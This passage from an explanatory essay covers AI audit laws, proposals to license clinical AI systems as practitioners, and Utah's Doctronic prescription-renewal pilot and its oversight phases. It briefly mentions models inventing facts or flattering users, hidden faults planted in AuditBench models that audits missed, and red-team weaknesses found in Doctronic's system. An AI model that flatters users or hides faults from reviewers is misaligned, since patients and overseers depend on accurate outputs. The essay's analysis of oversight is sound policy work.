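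The Illinois bill, which AVERI endorsed, comes closest to the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since a $1 million audit would cost any company the law covers at most 0.2% of its revenue. But an auditor who confirms that a company complied with the law has not necessarily shown that its models are safe.

California's two laws regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must disclose their qualifications and procedures, keep their records for at least ten years and avoid reviewing their own work. They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Organisations that want more recognition can apply for a state credential as an independent verification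 organisation. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while a trade group for software companies opposed them, arguing that separate California rules would add to a patchwork of standards.

An executive order on 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. Another new law, SB 1119, does require audits, though narrow ones. It makes operators of companion chatbots commission independent audits of child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

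The White House accord, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), promises wider coverage but has no legal force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the company's pledge to embed evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. McCandlish says the pledge is separate from METR's 11-week review. Embedded evaluators could see decisions as they happen, unlike one-off reviewers, but a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge.

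California does not require companies to commission an audit, but according to Mondaq, an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm. If courts gave a three-week review the same weight as a year-long investigation, companies would have good reason to buy the shorter one.

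## Licensing AI systems as practitioners

A licence determines whether a doctor may treat patients, and each hospital grants privileges that specify what the doctor may do there. An audit of an AI developer does not determine whether a clinic may let the developer's model treat patients. Several American proposals would license AI systems in much the same way as doctors. Utah has partly adopted this approach by letting a few companies' systems do work that state law reserves for licensed people.

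### Why device approval suits narrow tools

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device, using a process modelled on its reviews of hardware such as pacemakers and glucose monitors. The process suits a program that reads CT scans, because the developer can name the task and measure how well the program does it. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the process suits generative AI badly, since one model may interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and counsel patients. By April 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative models. Federal law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, and companies work hard to avoid the "device" label.

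Responsibility is also harder to assign. One company may build the underlying model, another may train it further for medicine, and others may add plug-ins. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the current rules make none of them clearly accountable for the result.

The objection applies less to individual uses of a general model than to the model as a whole. A regulator could still approve a general model for one task, such as renewing prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. Bressman himself says that the Utah system meets the FDA's definition of a device. But approving each task separately would be slow for a model that can do hundreds. A licence could also let a system move gradually from supervised to independent work.

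### Three designs for a licence

Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed such a licence in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. A system would first pass tests of the specific competences its developer claims for it, then work under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", much as a new doctor works in a hospital. Its licence would define which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a set threshold. A digital board would hear complaints, keep a public list of disciplined models, and have the power to demand a repair or suspend a licence.

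Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a stricter version in *JAMA* in April 2026, for systems that plan and carry out care without a person supervising each step. Bergman told Penn LDI that using AI to help existing doctors cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of them, so some systems will have to handle routine care alone. In his example, an AI at a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors might take a patient's history and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician.

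*The AI Medical Services Act* is a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a group that campaigns for changes in state policy. The institute's companion paper, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, presents the bill partly as an "Anti-California" strategy for attracting investment.

| | Bressman's group | Bergman's group | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Tests of each claimed competence | At least the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the USMLE, plus any relevant specialty exams | No set examination; the company shows insurance, background checks and a medical director |
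| Supervised period | Pilot in accredited centres | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases | Provisional licence for up to two years |
| Later checks | Yearly retests and performance reports | Renewal every one or two years | Yearly performance reports |
| Authority | Ideally a new federal board | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department | A new state board |
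| Liability | Developers for the more independent systems; clinicians and institutions for restricted or riskier ones | Much of the responsibility falls on the institution using the system | The licensed company, with a cap on some damages |

The two academic proposals come from the same institute but differ on examinations. A median-score requirement is stricter than the standard doctors face, since many pass with lower scores. It is still unlikely to stop a leading model, given how well GPT-5 did on USMLE questions. Bressman says passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can do well and still invent facts or flatter the user. An exam is still an easy way to reject weak systems, but it can't do much to identify the safe ones if nearly all of them pass.

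The Cicero bill makes entry easier in other ways. If the board has not decided within 90 days of receiving a complete application, the applicant gets a temporary licence after swearing that it meets the requirements. Any rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs the votes of two-thirds of the board. The board has 11 members, so four could block such a rule. The bill reserves four seats for specialists in fields such as health technology and requires only one member to be a doctor.

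Cicero argues that these rules stop doctors from using safety as an excuse to keep out competitors. That is a reasonable worry about any profession that regulates its rivals, but a board that needs eight votes to respond to evidence of harm may respond too late. The bill also lets doctors refer severely ill patients to a system when limits on its location or number of patients would otherwise exclude them. These patients may need help most, but mistakes are also most dangerous for them, and a model's performance on healthier people may not carry over to them.

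### Prescription renewals in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend rules for companies that want to test new products. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the field. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up whose AI renews prescriptions. The service began in January 2026.

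The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) states that it does not endorse or approve the technology. Doctronic therefore has permission to do licensed work, but nobody has certified that its system is competent to do it.

A patient proves their identity, photographs a pill bottle or old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The system checks the photograph against a prescription database. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment, or to renew prescriptions for controlled substances such as opioids. The original list of permitted drugs had more than 170 entries, including vitamin D and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

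Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. The reviewers must have a medical licence but need not be independent of the company.

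The early phases are also small for such a long list of drugs. If each of the first 250 patients renews one drug, there are fewer than two patients per drug on average. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 250 patients would still be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%, and finding none in all 1,250 would be compatible with a rate of 0.24%. At the lower rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 240 serious errors.

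Monthly sampling in the third phase could easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a particular dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000. Doctors who review 5% of renewals have a 39% chance of seeing at least one example that month, and those who review 10% have a 63% chance. Pharmacists know which renewals come from the AI and can ask for a doctor to review them, which may catch some of the mistakes that sampling misses.

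### What Utah has published

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Cases in which doctors disagreed with the system carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. These results show how the system performed in the pilot's first phase, when a doctor checked every request. The office had no robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later.

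Supporters also cite a comparison of Doctronic's AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), which favours the pilot, repeats both figures. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. More importantly, the visits were for new complaints, while a renewal system has to detect when a long-standing treatment is no longer suitable.

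### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The 11 of its 14 members who signed the letter wrote that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that a patient who renews without this may stay on the wrong treatment for years. At a March meeting, members had also asked who would be liable for mistakes, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example of what the AI might miss. A patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a rash or headache, and the doctor has to judge whether the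 drug caused it.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. It invited the board to examine the results as they came in.

The state's answer is sound for the first phase but does not cover the later ones, when a patient may receive the drug before any doctor has seen the case. The board compared the AI with a careful doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, in which case the AI's questions might be an improvement. A test of this would compare the AI with ordinary renewals by counting how often each misses a patient whose treatment should change. Agreement with a reviewing doctor is a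 weaker measure, because a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may simply accept it.

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the Doctronic programme but dropped two drugs from its list. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in late October, and it can be extended once by up to 12 more.

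Utah has approved further pilots. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla Health's can write new prescriptions, choosing among eight acne creams and gels. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots, in which August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises. Both companies need the state's written approval before they reduce human oversight.

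### A doctor and a model as licence holders

In some ways a model is easier to license than a person. A board could test it on thousands of cases, including rare diseases that a trainee might never see. If its weights and instructions stay the same, its knowledge won't fade after it passes.

An investigator can also replay a model's decisions. The Cicero Institute bill would make companies keep the weights and instructions of every version for two years. If a patient had a bad reaction to a drug, the board could run the same version on the same record, then add an allergy to the record and see whether the model still approved the drug. A human doctor's consultation can't be rerun this way. Two years may be too short, however, since the same bill requires insurance that lasts a year beyond the deadline for malpractice claims. Auditors with white-box access could also look for hidden faults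 in the model, although such inspections missed many of the faults that researchers planted in the AuditBench models.

These advantages depend on patients getting the version that the board tested. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the AI regularly and says it will use clinical outcomes to train it further. Utah's phases are based on the number of patients rather than the version of the system, so the version that reaches the third phase may differ from the one that doctors reviewed in the first. Under the yearly retest that Bressman's group proposes, a harmful update could stay in use for months.

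Retesting after each significant update would be safer, and it need not be expensive. The developer could run the old and new versions on 10,000 stored cases. If their answers differed in 2% of them, doctors would have to review only those 200 to see whether the update had made the answers better or worse. They would miss cases where both versions gave the same wrong answer, but those mistakes were already there when the board granted the licence.

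*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) suggests certifying particular AI-assisted workflows instead of the practitioner as a whole. It points to aviation, which separates a pilot's general certificate from the rating for a type of aircraft. Similarly, a clinic could need a new rating when it switched to a substantially different model, even if the same doctors used it.

A high exam score is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person, so both academic proposals also require supervised work with real patients. A pilot of a few hundred patients is a poor substitute for a new doctor's years under supervision. But supervised work could reveal more about a model than supervisors' overall ratings have revealed about doctors, because reviewers can compare each of the model's decisions with the patient's outcome.

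### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose a million people have a disease and a widely used model misses 1% of them, leaving 10,000 undiagnosed. If doctors also miss 1%, they leave the same number undiagnosed at the first visit. The results can differ when patients seek a second opinion, because another doctor may catch the error but the same model would probably repeat it.

If the second doctor's mistakes are independent of the first's, both miss the same person with probability $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, so 100 of the million would remain undiagnosed. A patient who gives the same information to another copy of the model gets the same answer, so all 10,000 remain undiagnosed.

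Doctors' mistakes are not fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone and doctors learn from similar textbooks. If each misses a share $p$ of cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation between mistakes | People still undiagnosed after two opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 5,050 |
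| 1 (two copies of one model) | 10,000 |

Even a slight correlation makes a second opinion much less useful than it would be if the two opinions were independent, though at a correlation of 0.5 the second doctor would still find about half the people the first one missed. The calculation assumes that a patient gets the right diagnosis if either doctor spots the disease, but two opinions also produce more false alarms than one.

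A clinic can regain some of this protection by sending doubtful cases to a person or to a product that runs on a different underlying model. Products with different brand names may run on the same model, so a licence could require the developer to name the underlying model.

Shared mistakes are easier to correct because a single repair fixes every copy of the model, while a medical board that discovers a common error among doctors has to retrain them one by one. But someone has to notice the model's error first. A doctor who misses far more cases than colleagues stands out, but a clinic that uses one model for everything has nothing to compare it with.

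### Sanctions and liability

Since a model cannot be punished, proponents would sanction the people responsible for it. Bressman's group would hold developers liable for the more independent systems, and supervising clinicians and their institutions liable for riskier ones. Lovén suggests a credential that would make its holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence.

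Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic may put a clinician's name on a prescription renewal, and the state's licensing division promises not to discipline that clinician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic.

A developer may be more likely to be sued than a doctor. If only eight in 280 negligent injuries lead to a claim, as in Localio's New York records, a doctor who negligently injures one patient has about a 97% chance of never facing a claim. At the same rate, a developer whose model injures 280 patients can expect about eight claims, all concerning the same product. The Cicero bill would weaken the pressure from lawsuits by capping damages for pain and other non-financial harm during the provisional period. The cap would not apply to gross negligence or to financial losses such as medical bills.

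Suspending a licence can protect patients even when it deters nobody. But unlike suspending a single doctor, suspending a model may take it away from hundreds of clinics on the same day. Bressman's group therefore also proposes milder measures, such as probation and compulsory repairs. The Cicero bill requires companies to plan for losing their licence and to hand over patients' records within 72 hours. A rural clinic that had relied on the model in place of a doctor would still need someone to take over its patients.
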